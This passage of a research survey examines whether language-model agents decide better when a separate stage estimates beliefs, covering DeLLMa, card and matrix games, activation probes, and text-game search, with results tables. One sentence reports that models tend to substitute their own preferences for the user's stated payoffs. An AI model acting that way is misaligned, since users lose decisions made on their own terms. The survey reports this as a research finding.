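A label is a point estimate, so it loses information, as the Tiger problem showed, but it can work if its categories match the decision. Vatsa and Eiers give the example of failed software tests at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. A failure may come from a new fault in the code or from an unreliable test. Ignoring a real fault wastes two hours of a developer's time, undoing a harmless change wastes one, and asking a person to look takes a quarter of an hour either way. The best choice is therefore to ignore the failure when the probability of a real fault is below 12.5%, undo the change when it is above 75%, and ask a person in between. A label naming one of these three bands is enough to choose the best action. Estimating 30% when the probability should be 50% does no harm because both are in the same band, but estimating 80% when it should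 be 70% leads to the wrong action. Whoever sets the bands has to know the payoffs and update the bands whenever the payoffs change.

Prose can include details that nobody thought to list beforehand, such as the fact that two clues came from the same message and shouldn't count twice. But its wording can be vague. "Likely" could mean 70% to one reader and 90% to another, and the van's cut-off lies between them.

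Probabilities avoid this vagueness, though they can look more exact than they are. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a list of options. Adding an irrelevant option typically shifted the other probabilities enough to turn 70% into anything from 63% to 76%. With 255 options, the range grew to between 46% and 86%. A single added option changed which one came top in only 5 to 6% of cases, unless it nearly duplicated an existing option. In the van negotiation, however, a shift of the smaller size could turn 82% into 77% and reverse the decision. A fixed cut-off is therefore meaningful only if the list of possible states stays the same from one call to the next.

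A probability may also omit something that the model would use to decide. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) examined this in medical diagnosis. Among cases with the same stated probability, the other evidence often still affected the model's choices, although only slightly for the strongest models. This is a reason to pass on the main evidence along with the numbers, as the sample prompt does.

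Longer tasks may need a different kind of record. In *PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the agent carries forward the user's request, a phrase describing its current progress, the actions it has tried since that progress last changed, the actions available and a few saved observations, but no probabilities. The researchers included the failed attempts because an agent given only its current progress may repeat them.

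### Should the decision stage see the raw signals?

If the decision stage had read the seller's messages itself, it might have caught the deadline. But a model with the full record may redo the analysis, as Lidayan and colleagues observed. When their agents chose an action from the belief alone, DeepSeek R1 used 62% fewer reasoning tokens and Gemini 2.5 Pro used 19% fewer.

Sun and colleagues tested how access to the evidence affects the choice. They gave GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, a table of past cases and a new case to classify. The model stated a probability, then picked a label under given penalties for false alarms and misses. The researchers counted how often the label was the best choice given the stated probability.

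| What GPT-5.5 had when choosing | No reasoning | Medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence only | 87.0% | 98.4% |
| The evidence and its stated probability | 89.9% | 99.8% |
| Its stated probability only | 87.7% | 100% |

With reasoning switched on, the model followed the probability almost perfectly whether or not it could see the evidence, so this test gives little sign that raw signals distract a strong model. But the test had only two actions and a tidy table, and following the probability is only right when the probability is accurate. In the same study, a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, stated poor probabilities on the table task, but its choices sometimes made up for them when it could still see the evidence. A decision stage that sees only the first stage's output could not correct errors in this way.

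How much the decision stage should see therefore depends on which mistake is more likely. If the analysis stage tends to omit things, the decision stage should have the messages. If the record is too long for models to track reliably, a short handover is safer. Jiang and colleagues compromise by always keeping the most recent observation, which adds little text and can't have been covered by earlier analysis. This would have saved the van deal only if the deadline had been in the last message.

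### Supplied every time or fetched on request?

When a program keeps the belief, it can send all of it to the model at every step, as Chattopadhayay and Halder's does, or wait for the model to ask, as in the household game of Kumar and colleagues. Waiting for requests suits large beliefs. The phone-support agent has 14 checks, each for a different fault, and the faults can combine into 16,384 possible states. That is too many to list in a prompt, but the model can ask a question with a short answer, such as how likely it is that roaming is off.

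But a model looks up a probability only when it judges that it needs one. A buyer already sure of a bluff has no reason to check, even though an outside figure would be most useful then. A belief that fits on a few lines should probably go into every prompt. For a larger one, the program can list the few most likely states, give the total probability of the rest to show how much the list omits, and leave the details for a query.

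### Should the model choose, or a formula?

In the van example, one line of code can compute $50p - 40$ and select "hold firm" when the result is positive. A language model without reasoning sometimes gets even problems this simple wrong. GPT-5.5 did so about 12% of the time when given its own probability. With reasoning it made no mistakes, so replacing that step with code would save money but not improve the choice.

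Code has a larger advantage when one decision leads to another. Vatsa and Eiers simulated a coding task in which each move takes time and the true probabilities are known. A language model that chose every move itself took 32.2 to 33.0 minutes per task on average. When a standard planning algorithm chose the moves using a language model's probability estimates, the average fell to 29.9 minutes, the same as when the algorithm used the true probabilities. The estimates were good enough for planning, but the model used them poorly when it chose the moves itself.

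Their phone-support test compares advising a model with acting for it. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, solved 31 of 114 tasks alone. It solved 69 when its prompt included the computed order of checks, and 99 when the prompt also included the exact wording of every message. When the program carried out the moves itself and called the model only for unexpected turns, they solved 102 with about a quarter of the calls. Claude Opus 5.5 improved only from 111 to 113, but its calls per conversation fell from 17 to 0.6. In a separate test on software bugs, the program only suggested when the agent should stop, and the agent followed 6.5% of the suggestions.

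Careful handling of uncertainty contributed little to the gain in phone support. With the checks in random order, the pair still solved 97 tasks, and a version that planned over full beliefs solved 93, fewer than with the fixed order. Qwen's main fault was passing customers to a human while checks remained, which the program prevented. Beliefs mattered more in a test of ordering stock, where better estimates of demand and delivery times raised the score of a published ordering rule from 0.445 to 0.531, and replacing the rule with a computed one raised it to 0.611.

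A formula needs a complete list of actions and a number for every payoff. It also acts on whatever probability it receives. Given 90%, it holds firm, whereas a model that read "the other buyer needs an answer by Friday" in the notes might reconsider. An opponent who adapts can also exploit a predictable formula, as in the Rock-Paper-Scissors example. However, a formula does apply the payoffs it is given. Language models tend to fall back on their own preferences instead of the user's, according to Sun and colleagues' summary of *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026).

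### DeLLMa

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, built an early and much-cited system that leaves the final choice to a calculation. In their main test, the user is a farmer deciding which fruit to plant, and the evidence is a report on the fruit market from the US Department of Agriculture. The system works in four steps:

1. **List the states.** The model names the unknown factors that will affect the farmer's income, which might include the weather and consumer demand, and gives each a few possible values. A state is one value for every factor, so five factors with three values each make 243 states.
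2. **Forecast them.** The model rates each value on a six-point scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A program turns the ratings into probabilities, treating the factors as independent.
3. **Elicit utilities.** The program draws a sample of states and pairs each with every fruit. The model ranks batches of these pairs by how well they serve the farmer's goal. For example, it might compare pears in a dry year with grapes in a dry year. A statistical method called a Bradley–Terry model converts the rankings into a utility score for each pair.
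4. **Maximise expected utility.** The program averages each fruit's score over the sampled states and picks the fruit with the highest average.

If $S$ is the sample of states and $U(\theta, a)$ is the utility of action $a$ in state $\theta$, the last step is

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\theta \in S} U(\theta, a)$$

With GPT-4, DeLLMa picked the best fruit in 73.3% of problems and the best of several shares to hold for a month in 64.2%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 33.3% and 35.0% on the same tasks when asked directly, at a similar cost. These figures are historical, since all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

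They also rest on less evidence than they seem to. The 120 fruit problems are all the possible sets of two or more from the same seven fruits, in the same year. The most valuable fruit appears in 63 of them, so a method that could recognise only that fruit would score at least 52.5%.

One baseline asked the model for the unknown factors, then for their likelihood, then for a decision. This analyse-then-decide agent, made only of prompts, often did worse than guessing on larger choices, so separating the steps wasn't enough by itself. In another comparison, the researchers replaced the forecasts with equal probabilities for every value. GPT-4's score fell only from 60.0% to 58.3% (both with a smaller sample of states), and Gemini 1.5's from 47.5% to 45.8%. Claude 3 lost more, falling from 40.8% to 32.5%. For two of the three models, then, most of the benefit came from comparing fruits under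 many imagined conditions and averaging the results, rather than from knowing which conditions were likely.

### After DeLLMa

Later work has changed or tested each part of this recipe. *Value of Information* (2026) also has a model assign probabilities to hidden factors, but adds information-gathering actions. Before asking the user a question, it simulates the possible answers, has the model re-estimate the probabilities after each one, and calculates how much the answer would improve the decision. *UtilityMax Prompting* (2026) instead has the model do the calculation. The user writes the goal as a formula, and the model estimates each term separately and looks for the answer with the highest expected utility.

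*PlanU* (2025) retested DeLLMa with Mistral-7B, a small open model, on a block-stacking puzzle where moves have uncertain effects. DeLLMa beat ordinary step-by-step prompting on two-step puzzles but got much worse as the number of steps grew. It makes one decision from one forecast, so it cannot update its belief after a move goes wrong.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) also casts doubt on the third step. The researchers asked language models to estimate how much a person would pay for various items. If a person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, the fair payment for swapping them should be $10. The models' answers broke such rules badly enough that no single utility function could summarise them. DeLLMa uses rankings rather than prices, so the result doesn't apply to it directly. Still, when the user can supply the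 payoffs, as the van's buyer can, a builder has good reason not to ask a model to guess them.

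## Does the separation improve play against other agents?

Game-playing agents usually do better when they have an explicit step for interpreting the other players' behavior, but most of the experiments are small or change several things at once. In the most detailed study, Sobotka and colleagues found that giving a model a fairly accurate belief about its opponent changed its moves a great deal but did not reliably raise its payoffs.

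### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Sobotka and colleagues studied three open models from 2024 and 2025: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models faced three kinds of game:

- In repeated matrix games, two players choose action A or B at the same moment, and the prompt lists the payoffs. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer from up to 30 earlier rounds.
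- In an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet over as many as three rounds. The model has to infer the other players' cards.
- In The Chameleon, four players see a list of 16 words. Three of them know which word is the secret one, and the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. If the vote is right, the chameleon can still win by guessing the word.

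The researchers used two methods to measure what the models had inferred. First, they asked each model directly, for example, how probable it was that its opponent would play A. The model's answer is its stated belief. Second, they trained probes on the models' activations, which are the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text internally. A probe is a small statistical model that predicts a particular fact from these activations. The researchers trained the probes on games whose hidden facts they knew, then tested them on new games. Each probe used the activations from just before the model chose its action, and the probe's prediction is called the decoded belief.

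Decoded beliefs were more accurate than stated beliefs in four of five comparisons: the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of a matrix game, an opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. Some stated beliefs were barely more accurate than always giving the most common answer. Stated beliefs were more accurate only for the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers could not train an ordinary probe and used a cruder measure.

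A probe might compute the answer from moves and payoffs that the model has merely stored. To test this, the researchers trained an equally simple predictor on the raw game record. It did almost as well as the probe at predicting the opponent's strategy, which is roughly how often the opponent has played A so far. It did no better than chance at predicting the equilibrium or which of two types the opponent was, while the probe did clearly better. The language model had evidently done some of the inference for those two.

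The gap between decoded and stated beliefs matters for two-stage agents because a language model used for analysis can pass on only what it states, so the decision stage may never receive some of what the model has inferred. But the models in this test had to answer immediately, without written reasoning, whereas an analysis stage can normally reason before it answers.

### Chained inferences and long games

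The models' beliefs became less accurate when one inference depended on another. Sobotka and colleagues told the models that the opponent was one of two types and varied how hard the types were to tell apart. In the easiest version, the prompt gave each type's probability of playing A, so the model only had to compare those probabilities with the opponent's record. The larger models' beliefs about the type were right more than 75% of the time. In the next version, each type behaved differently in "red" and "blue" rounds, and accuracy fell below 65%. In the hardest version, the prompt gave only the payoffs for each type, so the model had to work out each type's equilibrium strategy before comparing it with the record. Accuracy stayed low or fell further, in some cases almost to chance.

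The models' choices followed a different pattern. When all three versions included the payoffs, both models chose the best response to the opponent's true type more often in the hardest version than in the easiest. In the hardest version, Llama 3.1 did so 94% of the time and Qwen3 86%. The researchers suggest that the models may have chosen directly from the opponent's past moves and the payoffs, without first settling on a type. If so, making an agent name the opponent's type before it acts may add a difficult and unnecessary step.

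Beliefs also drifted away from Bayes' rule as games went on. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 28% of the time and the other 63%. Each time the opponent plays A, the odds in favour of the second type should rise by a factor of 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. After each round, the researchers measured how closely the logarithm of the actual change in the model's odds, expressed as a factor, correlated across games with the logarithm of the correct factor. For decoded beliefs, the correlation fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 of the matrix games, and by the third turn of poker and The Chameleon. Llama 3.1's early updates in the matrix games were about the right size, but it increasingly underreacted to new evidence. The opponent's first and latest moves were also easier to recover from its activations than those in between. An opponent could exploit this by behaving well at the start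 and end of a negotiation and cheating in the middle.

### From belief to move

In a matrix game, once a model has estimated how likely its opponent is to play A or B, it only has to average each action's payoffs, weighted by those probabilities, and pick the action with the higher average. This is the same arithmetic as in the van negotiation.

Sobotka and colleagues did this calculation for 1,000 games, using each model's decoded belief. The best response to that belief would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 closed only 34.4% of the gap between random and perfect play, and acting on its decoded belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap. Best responses to the models' stated beliefs would also have earned more than their actual play.

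The 95% figure overstates how uniform the problem is. The comparison uses the probability a model gave each action, so a model that gave 90% to the better action still counts as falling short. The overall conclusion held when the researchers used only each model's most likely action. Llama's 34.4% shows that its shortfall was large.

Some of the shortfall also has causes other than wrong beliefs about the opponent. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, and in half of all such games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In their sample prompt, for example, B earns 9.6 or 7.9, while A earns 4.2 or 4.4. A model that plays A has failed to compare the payoffs, and a better belief about the opponent would not help. The researchers also warned in the prompt that players might adapt. This opponent never did, so a model that gave up points to try to influence later rounds would have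 scored worse.

To test whether the decoded belief influences the choice, the researchers altered the activations directly. In poker, they added the pattern that the probe associates with an opponent holding a high card, then compared the model's choices with those it makes when the opponent does hold one. In the matrix games, the equivalent change moved the models' choices in the right direction in about 70% of trials. For gpt-oss in poker, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance. The belief therefore has some influence, but the models may base their choices mostly on other information.

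The researchers then wrote the decoded belief into the prompt. This resembles a two-stage agent in which the probe does the analysis and the language model decides. The written belief substantially changed the models' choices but did not consistently increase their earnings across 2,000 trials each of the matrix games and poker and 300 of The Chameleon.

Putting the written belief in the prompt did reduce one fault, the model's preference for the action labelled A. Without it, the model often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the best response to the decoded belief. When B was the best response, the model gave B a much lower and more variable probability. Listing B first made no difference, so the preference was for the letter rather than the first option.

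The main prompt allowed only a brief answer, such as a single letter in the matrix games, so the models had to combine the belief with the payoffs without writing down the arithmetic. The experiment therefore shows that an accurate belief is not enough for a decision stage that cannot reason in writing, but most agents built in 2026 don't work under that restriction.

### Newer models and room to reason

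In an appendix, Sobotka and colleagues repeated the tests of stated beliefs on three newer models. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, and let GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 reason before answering. The companies do not give outside researchers access to these models' activations, so there are no decoded beliefs to compare with the stated ones.

Reasoning helped with most of the earlier problems. The two models that reasoned, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, stated much more accurate beliefs in almost every game. When the opponent behaved differently in red and blue rounds, they identified its type more accurately than in the simpler version, perhaps because the extra strategies gave them more evidence. GPT-5.4 mini became less accurate in those games, as the open models had. All three models' updates still drifted from Bayes' rule, though the reasoning models' updates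 drifted more slowly. The reasoning models also mostly lost the preference for a particular letter, while GPT-5.4 mini favoured B.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's written reasoning included its beliefs about the opponent's strategy. A single call to a reasoning model can thus produce such a belief, which the researchers had added to the prompt by hand, and then compare the payoffs.

The researchers tested whether GPT-5.4 mini's moves were best responses to its own stated beliefs. In the two-action games, best responses would have earned more in only 8.5% of trials. With three actions per player, that rose to 28.1%. This is probably partly because best responses take longer to calculate in the larger games. Another reason is that beliefs affect which move is best more often in those games. When payoffs are random, one action is best whatever the opponent does in half of two-action games, but in only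 a ninth of three-action games.

They did not report the same payoff comparison for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it remains unclear how well a reasoning model acts on its stated beliefs in these games. In the classification test by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.5 with reasoning almost always chose the best label for the probability it had stated. That is some reason for optimism, but the test had two actions and no opponent.

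People show a similar gap. In Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (2008), volunteers played 14 matrix games with three actions per player and stated what they expected their opponents to do. On average, they failed to best-respond to their stated beliefs in almost half of the games. GPT-5.4 mini's 28.1% isn't directly comparable, because the model could see its opponent's earlier moves, while the volunteers played each game once.

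### Telling the model to read its opponent

Other researchers built agents with a step for reading the opponent, then removed the step to see how much worse the agents played. In an early study of this kind, *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman, 2023) gave OpenAI's code-davinci-002 worked examples of strategic reasoning. In one game, a player called Bob can see whether the hidden state is hearts or spades, but the model is shown only Bob's move. The examples taught the model to work out what the move would earn Bob in each state and infer the state in which he had most reason to make it. The model then chose its own best response.

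The model made the right choice in 14 of 15 hidden-state games with the belief step, compared with 7 of 15 when its worked examples left the step out. In a related game, where the model had to judge whether the other player was telling the truth, it scored 50 out of 50 with the step and 33 out of 50 without it.

Gandhi and colleagues also had 11 people negotiate with three versions of their agent over how to divide hats, books and balls. The two sides valued the items differently, and neither knew the other's values. The agent scored 7.6 on average with the belief step, 6.7 without it and 4.8 without any written reasoning. The people who faced the full version also scored slightly higher, at 6.30 instead of 6.21, so the agent's gain did not leave them worse off.

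These tests isolate the belief step fairly well because they left the other reasoning in place. However, the hidden-state games had one correct answer that followed directly from the payoffs, and the model stated its belief and made its choice in a single prompted chain of reasoning. The results therefore support writing down an inference before acting on it, but they do not show that a separate call would work better.

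Suspicion-Agent, the GPT-4 card player that Guo and colleagues built in 2023, used separate prompts for estimating the opponent's cards and choosing a move. In *PolicyEvol-Agent*, Yu and Feng (2025) list its results in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game played with two kings, two queens and two jacks. Against four conventional programs, Suspicion-Agent won an average of 62 chips per 100 games with GPT-4 and lost about 55 with GPT-3.5. When Yu and Feng ran it on Alibaba's Qwen-Max, it beat three of the four programs and lost to the fourth. The same prompts can win or lose depending on the model, but these figures don't measure how much the step for reading the opponent contributed.

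Yu and Feng tested that step directly in their own agent, PolicyEvol-Agent, which is also built on Qwen-Max. The agent keeps a running description of how it and its opponent tend to play each type of card. During a game, it uses this description to estimate the opponent's card and its own prospects. It then estimates how well each possible action would do and recommends one. After the game, it reviews what happened. Yu and Feng removed one part of the agent at a time and recorded the chips won or lost over 100 games.

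| Version of PolicyEvol-Agent | Against CFR, a program that approximates an equilibrium | Against DMC, a program trained by playing itself | Against Suspicion-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | +35 | +12 | +41 |
| No beliefs about the current hand | −13 | −30 | −21 |
| No description of playing habits | +6 | −23 | −28 |
| No comparison of actions | −21 | −56 | −44 |
| No review after each game | −7 | −16 | +19 |

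Removing the beliefs turned the agent's three wins into three losses and lowered its results by 42 to 62 chips. Removing the comparison of actions lowered them more, by 56 to 85 chips. This agent therefore depended even more on working out the consequences of each action than on reading the opponent.

Luck could explain much of these differences. An agent can win or lose 1 to 14 chips in a game. If the typical swing is 4 chips, chance alone would move a 100-game total by about 40 chips. The complete agent did best against all three opponents, which makes pure luck less likely, but the exact ranking of the parts is uncertain.

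### What the opponent knows about the agent

Poker theory predicts that an agent may also need to consider what its own moves reveal. *Evaluating and Enhancing LLMs Agent Based on Theory of Mind in Guandan* (Yim, Chan and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a Chinese card game in which two teams of two compete to get rid of their cards. One version of the agent planned its moves without analysing the other players. A second version inferred the other players' likely cards and habits before planning. A third also considered what the other players might have inferred about it.

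| GPT-4 Turbo's average score | Against a simple rule-based team | Against DanZero+, a strong trained program |
|---|---|---|
| Plans without reading the other players | +2.98 | −2.97 |
| Reads the other players | +3.32 | −3.14 |
| Also considers how they read it | +3.40 | −0.88 |

Reading the other players helped a little against the weak team but not against the strong one. Most of the improvement against DanZero+ came when the agent also considered how its opponents saw it. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained much less from the same instructions, improving from −3.40 to −3.00, perhaps because it could not follow the more complicated reasoning. Each score comes from only 40 games, so GPT-4 Turbo's improvement against DanZero+ may partly be luck.

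The comparison comes close to testing the reading step alone. Every version used the same trained program to shortlist moves, because a player can have more than 80 legal moves and the models rarely looked past the first few on the list. However, when Yim and colleagues added the reading step, they also merged the planning and evaluation prompts to save money, so the merged prompt could have contributed to the improvement.

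### When a program makes the choice

*Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolates the prediction of another player's actions more cleanly. Its DTPAgent plays Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks work together to serve dishes. One copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, predicts what the other cook will do next, and another copy predicts how the kitchen will change. A program uses these predictions to simulate ten possible futures for each action, then picks the action that leads to the best one.

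The researchers replaced the partner predictions with random guesses and changed nothing else. Prediction accuracy fell from 50–62%, depending on the kitchen layout, to about 17%, and the team's scores dropped markedly. Predicting that the partner would repeat its action from the most similar past situation was also less accurate than using the model, at 14–24%, and led to lower scores.

This is good evidence that an accurate reading of a partner can improve play when the decision stage uses it systematically. Predictions were useful even though the model was wrong in 38% to 50% of cases. But the test probably overstates how much the agent would lose by ignoring its partner, because a random prediction misleads the search and is worse than no prediction. The method also suits cooperation particularly well. It judges an action by its best simulated future, which is reasonable when the other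 player wants the same outcome, but an opponent would try to prevent that future.

Jing and colleagues also compared DTPAgent with ProAgent, a language-model agent that reasons in prose about its partner's beliefs. DTPAgent generally scored higher when both used the same underlying model. The two agents differ in several ways, but the result fits the pattern in the matrix games, where using a model's beliefs to calculate an action worked better than letting the model choose one.

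### When a program does the reading

Li, Wang and Huang (2026) reverse these roles in *PokerSkill*, a system for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Conventional code interprets the situation and a language model chooses the action. The models they tested know a good deal about poker strategy but can still misread a hand. In one example they cite, Claude Opus 4.6 held a seven and a four with two more fours on the table, but it described its cards as a king and a queen and said it had no pair.

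PokerSkill's code classifies the player's hand, the shared cards and the betting pattern so far. It then retrieves advice that human experts wrote for that situation and limits the model to a few reasonable actions. In April and May 2026, the researchers tested it against GTO Wizard, a strong program that plays close to an equilibrium. Results are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, each followed by one standard error.

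| Player | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| PokerSkill's rules with no language model | Not applicable | −132 ± 19 |

All three models lost less with PokerSkill. The improvement is a little over two standard errors for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so it is unlikely to be chance, but only about 1.2 standard errors for Claude Opus 4.7. All three are reasoning models and ran at high or maximum effort, so extended reasoning alone was not enough for them to play well.

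Even so, the result doesn't show that separating interpretation from action caused the improvement. PokerSkill also gave the models expert strategic advice and ruled out bad moves. A version that used only the rules, and always took the first action on the permitted list, did as well as GPT-5.5 with an ordinary prompt. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate the contributions of the expert system and the model. A version that gave the model a description of its cards and the betting pattern, but no advice on how to play, would be a much better test of whether the separation helps.

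### Do correct intermediate answers go with winning?

In *GAMEBoT*, Lin, Roberts and colleagues (2025) also studied the connection between interpretation and results, by having 17 language models, all from 2024 or earlier, play eight games against one another. Before each move, the models had to answer two or three questions about the position, and a program checked the answers. In Surround, for example, where each player steers a growing line and tries not to hit anything, a model had to list the contents of the neighbouring squares, name the safe moves and say whether each led to a long enough path.

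Models that answered these questions well usually won more. Averaged over all eight games, the correlation between the two scores was about 0.92 across the 17 models. This doesn't establish that the correct answers caused the wins, because a more capable model is likely to be better at both.

In Texas hold'em, where luck and risk matter more, the correlation was only about 0.32, which is too weak to rule out chance with 17 models. Gemini-Pro, an early Google model, scored only 10% on the questions but had one of the best results. Llama 3.1 405B scored 68% and lost more than it won. The smaller Llama 3.1 70B sometimes mistook two pair for a full house and bet all its chips, so a single misreading could outweigh many correct ones. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated their chances competently but folded too often, even when they could have stayed in the hand for free.

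A model can also interpret the situation almost perfectly and still follow a poor rule. In Pong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 97% for its intermediate answers, the highest of any model, but its results were mediocre. It predicted where the ball would go, then tried to line up the exact centre of its paddle with that point. Because the paddle moved in steps, this was sometimes impossible, and the paddle jittered back and forth and missed.

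Lin and colleagues tested whether the questions improved play by matching models against copies of themselves in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. One copy received the questions along with expert tips, and the other had to name a move immediately. GPT-4o with the questions won 18 of 20 games of tic-tac-toe and 15 of 20 games of Connect Four. Its wins fell to 14 and 12 when the other copy could think step by step in its own way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained less, and against a copy that could think freely it only tied at Connect Four, with 10 wins each. Players can see the whole board in both games, so the results reflect organised analysis in general, not the ability to infer hidden information. The expert tips may account for some of the benefit.

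Lin and colleagues wrote a looser prompt for reasoning models, without the strict sequence of steps, because they found that too much structure could limit these models' performance. An analysis stage that helps an older model may therefore hinder a newer one that can already analyse the position.

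## Does it help when there is no opponent but the world is partly hidden?

Language models search a partly hidden world better when a separate program gives them an accurate belief about it. Writing their own beliefs helps agents less reliably. Without training, agents that do this often do worse than agents that keep the whole history, and much of what they gain with training comes from the training itself.

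These tasks avoid the main difficulty of poker because no opponent is trying to mislead the agent. The classical result therefore applies, so a correct belief can replace the history without loss. The open questions are whether a language model can use such a belief and whether it can produce one.

### A belief the agent can look up

Kumar and colleagues tested the use of beliefs in three text games. In ALFWorld, a household game, the agent must find an object and complete a task with it within 30 actions. In ScienceWorld, it carries out school science experiments, such as boiling a liquid or growing a plant, in a ten-room house. In BabyAI, it moves one square at a time around a small room and sees only part of the room at once. They tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, all without further training.

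One ALFWorld task was to heat an egg and put it in the bin. Sonnet asked the program where the egg might be, and the program listed three countertops, the fridge, the microwave, the sink and the bin, at 14% each. After each failed search, the program rules that place out and rescales the rest. This is the correction step of a Bayes filter, assuming that searches never miss anything. The prediction step changes nothing, because objects stay put until the agent moves them. After Sonnet had searched the fridge, the countertops and the microwave, the program put the sink and the bin at 50% each. Sonnet found the egg in the bin and finished the task in 20 actions. In a run without these probabilities, it used all 30 allowed actions on places such as shelves, drawers and stove burners, and never looked in the bin.

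The researchers compared four versions of each agent. One had no help, one could query the belief, one had a checker called WALL-E that rejected impossible actions before they used up a turn, and one had both. Queries did not use up turns. The score was the reward an agent had earned by each point in the action budget, so it measured speed as well as success.

Agents with both aids did better than unaided agents in every case, and generally better than agents with only one. Llama on ALFWorld, for example, improved with each aid alone and improved more with both. Kumar and colleagues plot these gains as curves without stating their size, so it is less clear how large the gains are than that they exist.

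Sonnet gained little on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld because it could already do nearly all the tasks, though the belief made it slightly faster. It had more room to improve on BabyAI, where the belief helped substantially. The checker made little difference there, probably because Sonnet rarely attempts impossible moves.

### Knowing what remains possible

The belief program also keeps an ordinary record of what the agent has seen, and that record might have caused the improvement. The researchers tested this with a version that kept only the record. When queried about an object the agent hadn't found, this version returned only that the object had not been observed yet. The record alone helped the two small models in some settings on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, but the full belief program consistently helped them more.

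This control is informative, but it removes two things at once. One is knowledge of the games' rules for placing objects, which set the starting probabilities. ALFWorld never puts an egg on a shelf or in a drawer, and the belief program had this information while Sonnet did not. In ScienceWorld, Qwen3-14B queried the program for the location of a flower pot, and the program returned the greenhouse with certainty. Qwen planted its orange seed there and scored 100. In a run without the belief, it planted the seed in a bathtub and scored 39.

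When every remaining place is equally likely, an agent that knows where it has searched can work out the rest of the belief, except for those placement rules. Some of the belief's advantage over the record may therefore come from inside knowledge of the rules, and printing them in every agent's prompt would show how much. The researchers did not run the record-only version on BabyAI or with Sonnet. The BabyAI program can draw a map of the room, so Sonnet's large gain there might come more from the map than from the probabilities.

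In another control, Kumar and colleagues tested whether the probabilities matter by changing ALFWorld so that objects turned up in some places much more often than in others. They weighted the $k$-th most likely place by $1/k^{1.25}$. With seven possible places, the most likely has a 46% chance of holding the object and the least likely 4%. An agent that searches in order of probability needs 2.4 searches on average, compared with 4 for one that searches in random order.

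One group of agents received the probabilities, and the other received the same places in shuffled order without numbers. Both groups did about equally well by the end of the budget, but the agents with probabilities earned their reward considerably earlier. A ranked list might have worked just as well, since an agent only needs to know which place to try next when every search uses the same amount of the budget. Shuffling removed the ranking along with the numbers, so the experiment cannot show whether the numbers helped beyond the ranking.

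All these beliefs were hand-built and accurate, so the setup was much like giving an agent a nearly perfect analysis stage. The study doesn't show how useful a model's own analysis would be.

### When accurate foresight goes to waste

Accurate information does not always help, even when an agent can ask for it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that accept images try out actions in a simulator before taking them. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, navigating a house, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, including anything the agent could not see, so a simulated action showed what would really happen.

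| Model | Success without simulator | Success with simulator | Share of tasks in which it used the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5 mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
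| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator available. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly every task and declined the most. GPT-5 used it sparingly and improved on the frozen lake from 77% to 89%, though its average barely changed. When the researchers required every agent to simulate before acting, average success fell on all four tasks.

After a simulation, the agents often kept replanning without making progress or repeated the same actions in a loop. Success also fell as the number of simulations rose, although hard tasks may have prompted more of them. The limit on turns could also explain part of the decline. In Qian and colleagues' procedure, each simulated action uses up one of the agent's limited turns, whereas the belief queries in the household games did not use up turns. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and only the two GPT-5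 models' averages rose.

Kumar and colleagues conclude instead that a simulator, which predicts the future, is the wrong tool for an agent that is unsure about the present. In the earlier example of a driver who may have a car in the blind spot, an ordinary simulator has to assume either that the car is there or that it isn't, so it may simulate a future in which the lane is clear. If the chance of a car is 5%, ten simulated futures will all leave it out about 60% of the time. A belief includes the 5% probability explicitly. However, this argument does not explain the failures in the table, because the exact copy involved no guessing, and those agents used correct information about the future badly.

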